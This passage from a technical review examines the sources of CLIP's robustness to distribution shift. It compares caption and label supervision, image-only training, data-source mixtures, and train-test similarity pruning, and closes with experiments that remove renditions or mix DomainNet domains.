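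The two-step model learns mostly from the images alone. Classifiers trained from scratch on the 1.7 million labelled images reached at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet. The classes were also very uneven, with 280,351 images in the largest and one in the smallest. Sampling them equally raised the accuracy of a SimCLR-trained model from 15.0% to 32.1%.

The procedure still used language, since the labels came from a keyword search of the captions. Fang and colleagues argue that language's real contribution to robustness is that captions let researchers assemble a large and varied set of images without paying anyone to label it, and that this variety makes the model robust.

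### Prompts and contrastive losses

Two other features of CLIP could account for its robustness. One is the use of prompts at test time. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred tests on a trained CLIP model. They used OpenAI's templates, no templates, or random words around the class name, varied the number of templates from 1 to 80, and changed the class names and the number of synonyms. Some of these choices greatly reduced accuracy, but none raised effective robustness by more than random guessing would. CLIP's advantage therefore does not depend on well-chosen prompts. The tests don't show whether it matters that the class vectors come from text, because every version of the classifier was made from text.

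The other feature is the contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with SimCLR and similar methods, which compare images with other images. These models had little or no effective robustness, so contrastive training on ImageNet images is not enough to produce it. CLIP's loss compares images with text, but the ImageNet-Captions models trained with this loss were also no more robust than classifiers.

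### Where labels do better, and where captions do

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, found that the choice between captions and labels can matter even when the images come from the same source. They made labels from captions by keyword search, much as Fang and colleagues had, but used them to train classifiers from scratch. Some of these classifiers were more robust than CLIP when trained on 15 million images from LAION and on CC-12M, another web collection, but CLIP was always more robust when both were trained on YFCC. For example, with the same 2.2 million YFCC images, CLIP scored 16.7% on ImageNet and 10.8% on average under shift, while the classifier scored 15.1% and 8.4%.

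Label quality is one likely reason for the difference between the datasets. LAION's creators used an existing CLIP model to remove images that did not fit their captions, so a class name in a LAION caption is better evidence of what the image shows. If this explanation is right, CLIP contributed to the success of the classifiers that did well on LAION.

All these models had low accuracy. To get more accurate ones, Feuer and colleagues reduced the problem to 100 ImageNet classes and built a collection called CaptionNet, in which every image has both a caption and a label. Its core, ImageNet-100, has 124,000 images labelled by people, including more than 50,000 labelled by the team. LAION-100 and YFCC-100 have keyword labels. The table shows some results for ResNet-50 models (accuracy in per cent, rounded; "shift" is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A).

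| Training images | Number | CLIP, ImageNet-100 | CLIP, shift | Classifier, ImageNet-100 | Classifier, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 124,000 | 57 | 22 | 80 | 33 |
| LAION-100 | 454,000 | 40 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet-100 and LAION-100 | 578,000 | 58 | 32 | 81 | 44 |
| ImageNet-100 and YFCC images of 1,000 classes | 4.1 million | 70 | 33 | 55 | 18 |

Labels clearly outperform captions when the labels are accurate and there are only 100 classes. The last row shows the opposite case, in which Feuer and colleagues added 3.9 million YFCC images with keyword labels from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, most of which were not in the test. CLIP improved, but the classifier lost 25 points on ImageNet-100. They conclude that labels suit problems with few classes and little noise, and that captions suit large, noisy datasets with many classes. The zeros in the second row are weaker evidence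 for this. Other classifiers in the same paper did learn from keyword labels alone, so the training settings may partly explain the zeros.

In another experiment, they removed from the ImageNet-100 captions every word that did not occur in a class name or prompt. CLIP's accuracy fell from 57% to 48%, and its accuracy under shift from 22% to 18%, so the ratio between the two barely changed. The extra words seem to have improved accuracy overall without making the model more robust relative to its accuracy.

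A year later, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, trained more models on the same four sources, now named JANuS. CLIP's loss never gave an advantage in accuracy under shift in these experiments. On the 100 classes, a ResNet-50 classifier trained on 2.4 million images did about as well, with and without a shift, as OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million. However, CLIP's training set covers far more than those 100 classes, so much of what it learns doesn't help on this test.

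Feuer and colleagues also compared more than 650 published models. Among those trained on fewer than 400 million images, CLIP-style models were not reliably more robust on the full 1,000 classes or on 100 dog breeds, but they did have an advantage on 100 broader classes. This is consistent with the earlier rule that labels suit problems with few classes, because that rule is about the classes in the training data, not the classes a finished model chooses between. Broad classes are easier to distinguish by name. A CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M scored 74% on the broad classes but only 9% on the dog breeds, probably because few people name the breed when they caption a photograph of a dog.

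### Why the conclusions differ

Fang and colleagues compared models by effective robustness, which adjusts for ImageNet accuracy. In the JANuS study, Feuer and colleagues instead used average accuracy under shift, because the fitted line used to calculate effective robustness may not hold across different datasets and losses. By their measure, a classifier with 80% accuracy on ImageNet-100 should beat a CLIP model with 57% even if the two have the same effective robustness. When Feuer and colleagues say that labels give more robust models, they are often reporting that labels give more accurate ones. That is useful to someone with a limited number of images, but it is weak evidence about the source of CLIP's effective robustness.

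The two groups also trained their classifiers differently. On YFCC, Fang and colleagues used all 15 million images for SimCLR before adding labels, so a small and noisy set of labels was enough. Feuer and colleagues trained from scratch, so their classifiers saw only the images with a keyword match and depended heavily on correct labels. In one of their tests on ImageNet-100, keyword labels that were 89% correct lowered accuracy from 80% to 71%, even with the same number of images. The difference in training probably explains why CLIP tied with the classifiers on YFCC in one study and beat them in the other.

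Feuer and colleagues' objection to extrapolating from weak models applies to Fang and colleagues, whose CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions never exceeded 60% accuracy on ImageNet. But the more accurate JANuS models also show how much the training images matter. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images scored 96% on the 100 classes and 51% under shift. Another, trained on about the same number of images from the four JANuS sources, scored 91% and 66%.

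### What a set of photographs can test

ImageNet-Captions is well suited to testing whether captions help a model that learns from photographs, but much less suited to testing whether they help one that learns from many domains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used an automatic classifier of image style to estimate that renditions, such as drawings and paintings, make up 1.2% of ImageNet's training images and 13.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION. If ImageNet-Captions has the same share as ImageNet, it contains about 5,500 renditions, or five or six per class.

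Captions might matter more when the training images include more renditions of each object. A photograph and a cartoon of a dog have little in common visually, but a shared word in their captions might teach the model to treat them alike. A shared class label, "dog", could do the same. Which works better can't be tested on a dataset with almost no cartoons. Both models had learned little about drawings, with CLIP scoring 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch and the classifier trained on the same images scoring 10.8%. Kempf and colleagues later added other domains to ImageNet-Captions to make the comparison possible.

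The same limit applies to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), which describes using a language model to guide the training of a classifier. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 65.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and from 10.6% to 15.0% on ImageNet-R. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether the ImageNet-R gain is larger than a better classifier would be expected to show.

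CaptionNet offers some evidence from more varied images. When Feuer and colleagues added LAION-100 to ImageNet-100, accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose by only about 1 point for both CLIP and the classifier, but accuracy under distribution shift rose by 10.0 points for CLIP and 10.5 for the classifier. So the classifier gained as much from the web images as CLIP did, even though its labels for them came from a keyword search. But the two models started from very different accuracies, and the experiment did not control which domains the new images came from.

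### Image-only training at web scale

Since 2025, researchers have trained models on the kind of data CLIP uses, but without the captions. They mostly use DINO, which, like SimCLR, learns by relating different views of the same image. These models need a linear layer trained on ImageNet's labels to classify images, and researchers also add one to the CLIP models in these comparisons. The results therefore concern the image encoders and do not include any benefit of zero-shot classification.

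Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images with the same network and number of epochs. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, from 65.8% to 53.0% for CLIP and from 66.4% to 53.5% for DINO. Between CIFAR-10 and a newer version of its test set, DINO lost slightly less accuracy than CLIP (6.1 points against 7.9). The captions did help with fine distinctions. CLIP identified 74.7% of car models correctly, compared with 54.1% for DINO.

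Both of these shifts are from photographs to similar photographs. Another result suggests that the outcome might be different for drawings. Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images that CLIP encoded as similar and DINO did not, or the reverse. CLIP tended to group images of the same kind of object across different styles, while DINO responded more to colour and style. An encoder like CLIP's should therefore be better at recognising a sketch of a familiar object, though the comparison included no sketches.

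In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale, training DINO and CLIP models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, an open dataset modelled on OpenAI's. They mainly tested each encoder by connecting it to a language model and having it answer questions about images. CLIP stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models, called Web-DINO, continued to improve and had the higher average score from 5 billion upwards. CLIP's strength in reading charts and documents also depended on the images. With 2 billion parameters and the full dataset, Web-DINO scored 26.8% on these tasks and CLIP scored 36.1%. Training Web-DINO only on the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents raised its score to 40.4%.

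*DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a newer image-only model of that name, reports results under distribution shift for the largest Web-DINO model. It also covers three large CLIP-style models: EVA-CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. All figures are accuracies in per cent, with a linear layer trained on ImageNet.

| Model | Captions in training | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
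|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO | No | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| DINOv3 | No | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 79.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | Yes | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 71.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Yes | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 80.2 |

DINOv3 is within about a point of the two best CLIP-style models on every shifted test set in the table, and it beats EVA-CLIP on all of them. An image encoder can therefore become highly robust, even to renditions and sketches, without being trained on captions. In 2021, only models trained on captions had shown this kind of robustness.

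Web-DINO equals EVA-CLIP on sketches despite being 2 points less accurate on ImageNet, but it is almost 10 points behind on ImageNet-R, which seems too much for a 2-point difference to explain. Captions might account for the ImageNet-R gap, but so might the training images or model size, because EVA-CLIP trained on a different collection and has more than twice as many parameters. The fairest comparison would be with the CLIP models that Fan and colleagues trained on the same 2 billion images as Web-DINO, but the table in *DINOv3* does not include them.

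## What CLIP's web-scale training images contribute

The experiments with captions and labels suggest that most of CLIP's robustness comes from its images, as Fang and colleagues concluded. But web images are more numerous than ImageNet's and come from other sources, some closely resemble the test images, and many are drawings or paintings. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers have trained CLIP on collections chosen to vary one of them.

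The number of training images alone seems to matter as little for CLIP as it did for classifiers trained on random subsets of ImageNet. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2023), Tu, Deng and Gedeon tested models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION. On photographs with unusual colours, poses and other variations, all three groups followed the same trend, while models trained on OpenAI's private collection followed a different one.

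### Six sources of images

In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained separate CLIP models on image-text pairs from six sources. They varied the number of pairs and the length of training to get a line for each source, with ImageNet as the reference test set. The last column of the table lists the shifted test sets on which a source stood out.

| Source | Origin | Pairs | Stood out on |
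|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million | None |
| LAION | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
| CC-12M | Web pages, with the text written to describe each image | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums, mostly photographs | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | Stock images | 15 million | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million | None |

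On ImageNet-V2, which closely copies ImageNet, models trained on any of the six sources fell on the same line. On the other test sets, the lines differed, and no source was best on all of them. Careful editing did not guarantee robustness, since Wikipedia's images did no better than some barely filtered ones.

When Nguyen and colleagues trained on a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the line fell between those for 15 million pairs from either source alone, so the mixture did not combine the strengths of both. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the smaller mixture. As they raised LAION's share, the line moved smoothly from YFCC's to LAION's.

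Averaging the predictions of two separately trained models had the same effect on robustness as mixing their training data, so a dataset designer can estimate the robustness of a mixture without training a model on it. Supervised ResNets trained on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and a related dataset, CINIC-10, also had robustness between that of ResNets trained on each dataset alone, so the pattern does not depend on captions or on CLIP's loss.

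Nguyen and colleagues conclude that mixing sources dilutes the best one, and that sampling from every available source does not make a better dataset. But they compare mixtures with the best source for one particular shift. Someone who does not know what the test images will look like cannot pick that source in advance, and may prefer a mixture that is never the worst option.

### Why a mixture falls in between

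Nguyen and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. It resembles the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, except that the classifier now depends on its training data. An image of class $y$, which is again 1 or −1, is

$$x = y\theta + \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert}{\rho}\,z,$$

where $z$ is random noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The vector $\theta$ is the direction that separates the classes in this source, and $\rho^2$ is the ratio of signal to noise. The simplest way to train a classifier is to average $y_i x_i$ over the training images. This gives $\theta$ plus some noise, which shrinks as the number of images grows.

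Two test sets, say photographs and sketches, have directions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and signal-to-noise ratios $\rho_1^2$ and $\rho_2^2$. In high dimensions, accuracy on test set $j$ satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_j) = q\,\rho_j\cos(\theta_j, \theta).$$

The number $q$ depends on how many training images there are, how noisy they are and how the model learns from them. It is the same for both test sets, so it cancels when one equation is divided by the other:

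$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)} = \frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the line. Training on more images from the same source moves a model along its line, and the slope changes only if the source changes.

Now suppose a share $w$ of the training images comes from source A and the rest from source B. The average direction becomes $w\theta_A + (1-w)\theta_B$. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the directions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ scaled to length 1, the slope is

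$$\frac{\rho_2}{\rho_1}\cdot\frac{w\,u_2\cdot\theta_A + (1-w)\,u_2\cdot\theta_B}{w\,u_1\cdot\theta_A + (1-w)\,u_1\cdot\theta_B}.$$

If the inner products are positive, this fraction lies between its values for A alone and B alone. The table gives an example with invented numbers and $\rho_1 = \rho_2$. Its last column shows a model's accuracy on sketches when it classifies 84% of photographs correctly (a probit of 1).

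| Training images | $u_1\cdot\theta$ (photographs) | $u_2\cdot\theta$ (sketches) | Slope | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 60 |
| Source B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 84 |
| Half of each | 3.5 | 2 | 0.57 | 72 |

The classifier in this model uses a single direction for both photographs and sketches. A neural network can learn separate features for each, so the theorem does not prove that real mixtures must behave this way, but it does show that dilution can occur without any special property of CLIP.

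The same model suggests why filtering might help. Suppose a robust classifier filters the training data and is more likely to keep an example the more it agrees with the label. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training on the kept examples gives a higher slope, though no higher than the robust classifier's. LAION's filter worked similarly, keeping only pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the unfiltered pairs would be less robust.

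### Images close to the test images

CLIP might do well on a test set of sketches because it trained on the same sketches or very similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), measuring the similarity of two images as the cosine between their embeddings in a trained CLIP model. They found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%), 297 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R, and none in ObjectNet. Although near-duplicates are rare, similar images are common in LAION. For 98% of ImageNet-Sketch and 88% of ImageNet-R, the most similar training image was in LAION rather than ImageNet, compared with only 17% of ImageNet's own validation images.

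CLIP was also more accurate on test images that closely resembled an image in LAION. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose nearest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. The resemblance may not be the cause, since people may draw easily recognised objects more often. To test whether it was, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the closely similar images from LAION and trained CLIP again.

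They used ImageNet to decide how close was too close. For each test image $t$, let $s_{\text{IN}}(t)$ be its similarity to the nearest image in ImageNet's training set. They removed every LAION image $x$ for which

$$s(t, x) > s_{\text{IN}}(t)$$

for at least one test image $t$. For example, if a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to its nearest ImageNet photograph, a LAION sketch with a similarity of 0.8 has to go, while one with 0.55 can stay. No test image then has a closer relative in LAION than it has in ImageNet. The starting point was LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without redundant images, plus ImageNet's training images with captions such as "a photo of a dog". The table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent.

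| Pruned for | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 45.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 22.7 | 43.7 |
| All six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

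Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that set by 5.4 points, and pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that one by 3.4. Pruning for the four sets of photographs (the three in the table and ImageNet-V2) removed fewer than 400,000 images per set and barely changed accuracy. A classifier trained on ImageNet that scored 68.3% on ImageNet would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The pruned CLIP model scored 44.8%, about 30 points higher, so training images that closely resemble the test images account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

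The result does not seem to depend on which CLIP model measures similarity, because a larger one gave similar rankings. But the pruning left many images just under the similarity limit. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, 8.9 million LAION images were within 10% of the limit, compared with 131,000 ImageNet images. The nearest training image was no closer than in ImageNet, but far more images were almost as close.

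In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) removed test images instead of training images and reached a less favourable conclusion. Since OpenAI's training set is private, they looked for test images similar to those in YFCC100M, a Flickr collection that they treat as part of that training set. Without the similar images, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs altered by computer. They argue that overlap between training and test images explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. However, the remaining test images may be harder than the ones removed. Retraining on pruned training data avoids this problem because the test images stay the same.

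After fine-tuning, a test image's similarity to its nearest LAION image also predicts accuracy only weakly. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied CLIP models fine-tuned on labelled images from several domains and tested them on a domain left out of that training. The similarity between a test image and the text of its correct label, measured before fine-tuning, predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy was almost zero where this similarity was low and almost perfect where it was high. A related training image thus seems to help only if the model learned what the image shows. This evidence is partly circular, because CLIP also uses similarity to the label text to classify images.

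### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

Pruning training images by their similarity to test images does not remove a whole domain. A LAION sketch that resembles none of the test sketches stays in the training set, and a model can still learn from it what sketches look like. In their 2025 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore tried to remove every rendition, regardless of what it showed.

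The first step was to label 19,000 random LAION images by hand, and 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. The main criterion was texture. Images that kept the fine texture of real objects counted as natural, even if blurry or retouched, and images with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. Collages, images made up mainly of text, and other unclear cases went into an ambiguous class. When two more people relabelled 3,000 of the images, the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

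With these labels, the team trained two automatic classifiers, one to find natural images and one to find renditions. They set both to be strict, so that about 98% of the images selected from a validation set were of the right kind. The price was that each classifier missed more than half of the images it was looking for. Applied to LAION-200M, they produced two datasets:

- LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, nearly all photographs.
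- LAION-Rendition, with 16 million drawings, paintings and other renditions.

By the strict count, at least 7.9% of the images in LAION-200M are renditions. With ordinary settings the estimate is 13.9%, and another 25% of the images are ambiguous.

The labelling also showed that the test sets mix natural images with renditions. Of 1,000 images from DomainNet's Real domain, 111 were renditions, and of 1,000 from its Painting domain, 101 were natural. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used their classifiers to make cleaner versions of all the test sets.

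They then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the cleaned test sets, five of which contain photographs and seven renditions.

| Training set | Renditions in it | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | Almost none | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 4.5 to 7.9 million (estimate) | 37.0 | 39.6 |
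| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 13 million | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 16 million | 38.6 | 42.1 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. On the original test sets, accuracy on renditions fell less, from 40.7% to 22.0%, probably because some of the "renditions" in those sets are photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that collecting more photographs would not close the gap.

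Effective robustness changed in the same way. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, models trained on LAION-Natural were much closer to the line for ImageNet classifiers than other CLIP models were. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, their effective robustness matched that of models trained on ordinary LAION data. Training on renditions therefore explains much of CLIP's advantage on renditions, but something else must explain its advantage on unusual photographs.

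A model trained on LAION-Natural still recognises some renditions, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance with hundreds of classes. Part of this ability may come from non-photographic images that the filter missed, which would number more than a million if they made up 2% of LAION-Natural. ImageNet contains far fewer renditions, and removing them made no noticeable difference to the ResNet-50 classifiers the team trained as a check.

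The experiment's main comparison has a weakness because the two datasets were not balanced by object class. Some classes may be common among LAION's drawings and rare among its photographs, so LAION-Natural could lack those objects as well as the style. But a shortage of objects should also have lowered accuracy on photographs, which did not fall.

### How both pruning results can be right

Two studies with Mayilvahanan as first author reached seemingly contradictory results because they removed different images from CLIP's training data. In the 2023 study, CLIP kept most of its accuracy on sketches when its training images were no more similar to them than ImageNet's. In the 2025 study, it lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the 2025 study's new classifiers to check the 2023 dataset that had been pruned for all six test sets. The pruning had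 removed 5.5 million of an estimated 27.7 million renditions in LAION-200M, leaving 22.2 million.

Removing near-copies hurts CLIP's performance only slightly because millions of other renditions remain, but removing the whole style hurts it much more because almost none do. The 2023 measurements still stand, but the 2025 study changes their interpretation. The 2023 paper took them as evidence that CLIP learns features that generalize well from large and diverse data. It now appears that CLIP needs sketches in its training data, though not any particular ones. The 2023 paper also left open a question about compositional generalization, namely whether sketches of cats and photographs of dogs could together teach a model to recognise sketches of dogs.

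*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers four large CLIP models trained on different web collections. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R were similar, between 6.3% and 9.5%, and the paper concludes that robustness to artistic styles is largely independent of the training data. But large web collections usually include many renditions, and the comparison has no model trained without them. The results better support a narrower conclusion, that the exact choice of web collection matters little for ImageNet-R once renditions are present. The choice of collection did make a difference when the test images had altered hue or brightness.

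### Combining photographs and renditions

With LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition, researchers can also mix individual domains, whereas Nguyen and colleagues could only mix sources that each contained several. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. For a fixed number of images, average accuracy over both kinds of test was highest with mixtures between 1:1 and 3:1. It is unclear whether photographs or renditions should make up the larger share, because the paper's text and figure caption give opposite ratios.

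In a second experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of photographs. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs therefore help CLIP recognise renditions, but a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs.

These gains are compatible with the finding that mixing dilutes the best source, because effective robustness and accuracy are different measures. A model trained only on renditions is far above the ImageNet line on ImageNet-Sketch, partly because it is weak on ImageNet's photographs. Adding photographs makes it a better classifier overall but brings it closer to the line, which counts as dilution.

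### Unusual photographs

CLIP's advantage also varies among photographs. Tu and colleagues used ImageNet-X, which adds labels to ImageNet's validation images for features such as an unusual pose, background or colour. They compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models. For each feature, they calculated a model's effective robustness from its accuracy on images with that feature and its accuracy on all of ImageNet-X.

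CLIP models did better than expected on six of the ten features: colour, shape, texture, subcategory, and objects that were smaller or larger than usual. They did worse than the other models on unusual poses and partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), a longer follow-up, reports the same pattern.

The result for pose is surprising, because CLIP does much better than ImageNet classifiers on ObjectNet, where objects appear at random rotations. This may be because the poses in ImageNet-X come from ImageNet's own photographs, and ImageNet classifiers have trained on many similar images. Among CLIP models, those trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's collection were more robust to unusual poses and backgrounds.

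Tu and colleagues also tested images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. CLIP models classified these images by shape more often than ImageNet models did, though fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced the difference. Relying on shape should help with sketches, which have little texture. Tu and colleagues speculate that this reliance comes from CLIP's training objective. If so, relying on shape is not enough by itself to do well on renditions, because the models trained on LAION-Natural had the same objective and still did poorly on them.

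### Altered images and written words

The evidence so far concerns natural shifts, but Wang and colleagues also tested CLIP on synthetic ones. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to ImageNet's photographs, and Stylized ImageNet replaces their textures with those of paintings. Wang and colleagues made ImageNet-T themselves by writing the name of a wrong class in eight places on each photograph. The table compares CLIP's accuracy, in per cent, with that of ImageNet classifiers that use the same type of network.

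| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 76.1 | 35.1 | 39.2 | 20.2 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50 CLIP | 59.9 | 60.5 | 26.7 | 12.7 | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet | 78.7 | 44.7 | 50.8 | 30.6 | 75.0 |
| ViT-B/32 CLIP | 63.4 | 69.3 | 40.3 | 17.2 | 45.1 |

CLIP is well ahead on the renditions in ImageNet-R but behind on all three synthetic test sets. On the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C, it is behind mostly because these CLIP models are less accurate on ImageNet itself. The two ViT-B/32 models both keep about 64% of their ImageNet accuracy, and Wang and colleagues describe CLIP's effective robustness to synthetic shifts as comparable to that of ImageNet models.

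Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP has no advantage here because its training data contain no such images. But in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images, including blurry and noisy ones. If OpenAI's collection resembles LAION in this respect, CLIP did train on such images, but they were not enough to give it an advantage. Perhaps there were too few of them, or their captions too rarely named the object.

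Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C is therefore no longer a fair test of how web-trained models handle unfamiliar images. Their replacement, LAION-C, has six distortions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. LAION-C is about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image sets, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

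The 58 vision models that Li and colleagues tested averaged close to 60% or more on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, and much less on LAION-C. That gap is weak evidence that LAION-C's distortions were unfamiliar to the models, because Li and colleagues tuned them until people or a standard model could only guess at the highest intensity. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. Many of the models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the results provide little evidence about zero-shot CLIP.

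ImageNet-T is the one test in the table on which CLIP is clearly less robust. Words written on the photographs lowered the ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy by about 7 points and the CLIP ResNet-50's by about 37. The CLIP model predicted the written class in 40% of cases, which the ImageNet model almost never did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on images and text together, which teaches it to respond to an object's written name as well as its appearance.

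## How domain diversity changes CLIP's generalization

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could remove renditions from LAION only as a single group, because their automatic classifiers did not separate sketches from clipart or cats from penguins. Kempf and colleagues instead built smaller training sets from images that already had class labels and, in most cases, style labels. They tested domain generalization, which is whether CLIP can classify sketches without having trained on any. They also tested compositional generalization. In an example from their slides, CLIP trains on photographs of both cats and penguins but on sketches of cats only, and must then recognise a sketch of a penguin.

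### The four training mixtures

Every training set starts with ImageNet-Captions, the ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text. Kempf and colleagues added photographs from DomainNet's Real domain, so that every model trains on photographs of all 345 DomainNet classes. They then added different combinations of the other five domains: Clipart, Infograph, Painting, Quickdraw and Sketch.

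DomainNet has no captions, so a program generated them from six templates, such as "a {domain} of a {class}" and "a {class} depicted in a {domain}". For each image, the program picked a template at random and filled in the class name. It replaced {domain} with a general word, "image" or "picture", half of the time, and otherwise with a word for the style, such as "sketch" or "drawing" for sketches and "quickdraw" or "doodle" for Quickdraw. A sketch of a penguin could have the caption "a picture of a penguin" or "a penguin depicted in a drawing". The captions give the class and sometimes the style, but nothing else about the image.

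The 15 test classes are aircraft carrier, axe, banana, barn, bed, candle, lion, mountain, necklace, penguin, pizza, saxophone, television, tractor and traffic light. Kempf and colleagues drew them at random from the 147 DomainNet classes that match exactly one ImageNet class. They took at most one from each broad category, such as furniture or tools, and rejected a few that were too similar to classes they had already chosen.

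Let $D_0$ be the photographs with their captions, $D_i$ the test domain, $C_2$ the 15 test classes and $C_1$ the other 330. $D_i^{C_1}$ is the set of images in the test domain that show one of the 330 classes. The table describes the four mixtures when the test domain is Sketch ("CG" stands for compositional generalization).

| Mixture | Training data | Penguins in training | Sketches in training |
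|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-only | $D_0$ | Photographs | None |
| Leave-out-domain | $D_0$ and the four other domains | Photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, Quickdraw | None |
| CG low-diversity | $D_0$ and $D_i^{C_1}$ | Photographs | Cats and 329 other classes |
| CG high-diversity | $D_0$, $D_i^{C_1}$ and the four other domains | Photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, Quickdraw | Cats and 329 other classes |

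All four models are tested on the same sketches of the 15 test classes ($D_i^{C_2}$). Each model classifies them zero-shot among all 345 classes, so a random guess is right 0.3% of the time. Kempf and colleagues used OpenAI's prompts and added six for styles those prompts lack, such as "a clipart of a {class}". They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the per-class accuracies.

Adding domains would normally make a training set larger, so Kempf and colleagues removed images to compensate. The sizes vary between test domains, but for a given test domain, the last three mixtures in the table have the same number of images, and Natural-only has slightly fewer. The removal roughly preserved the proportions of domains and of classes within them, so a more diverse mixture has fewer images in each added style.

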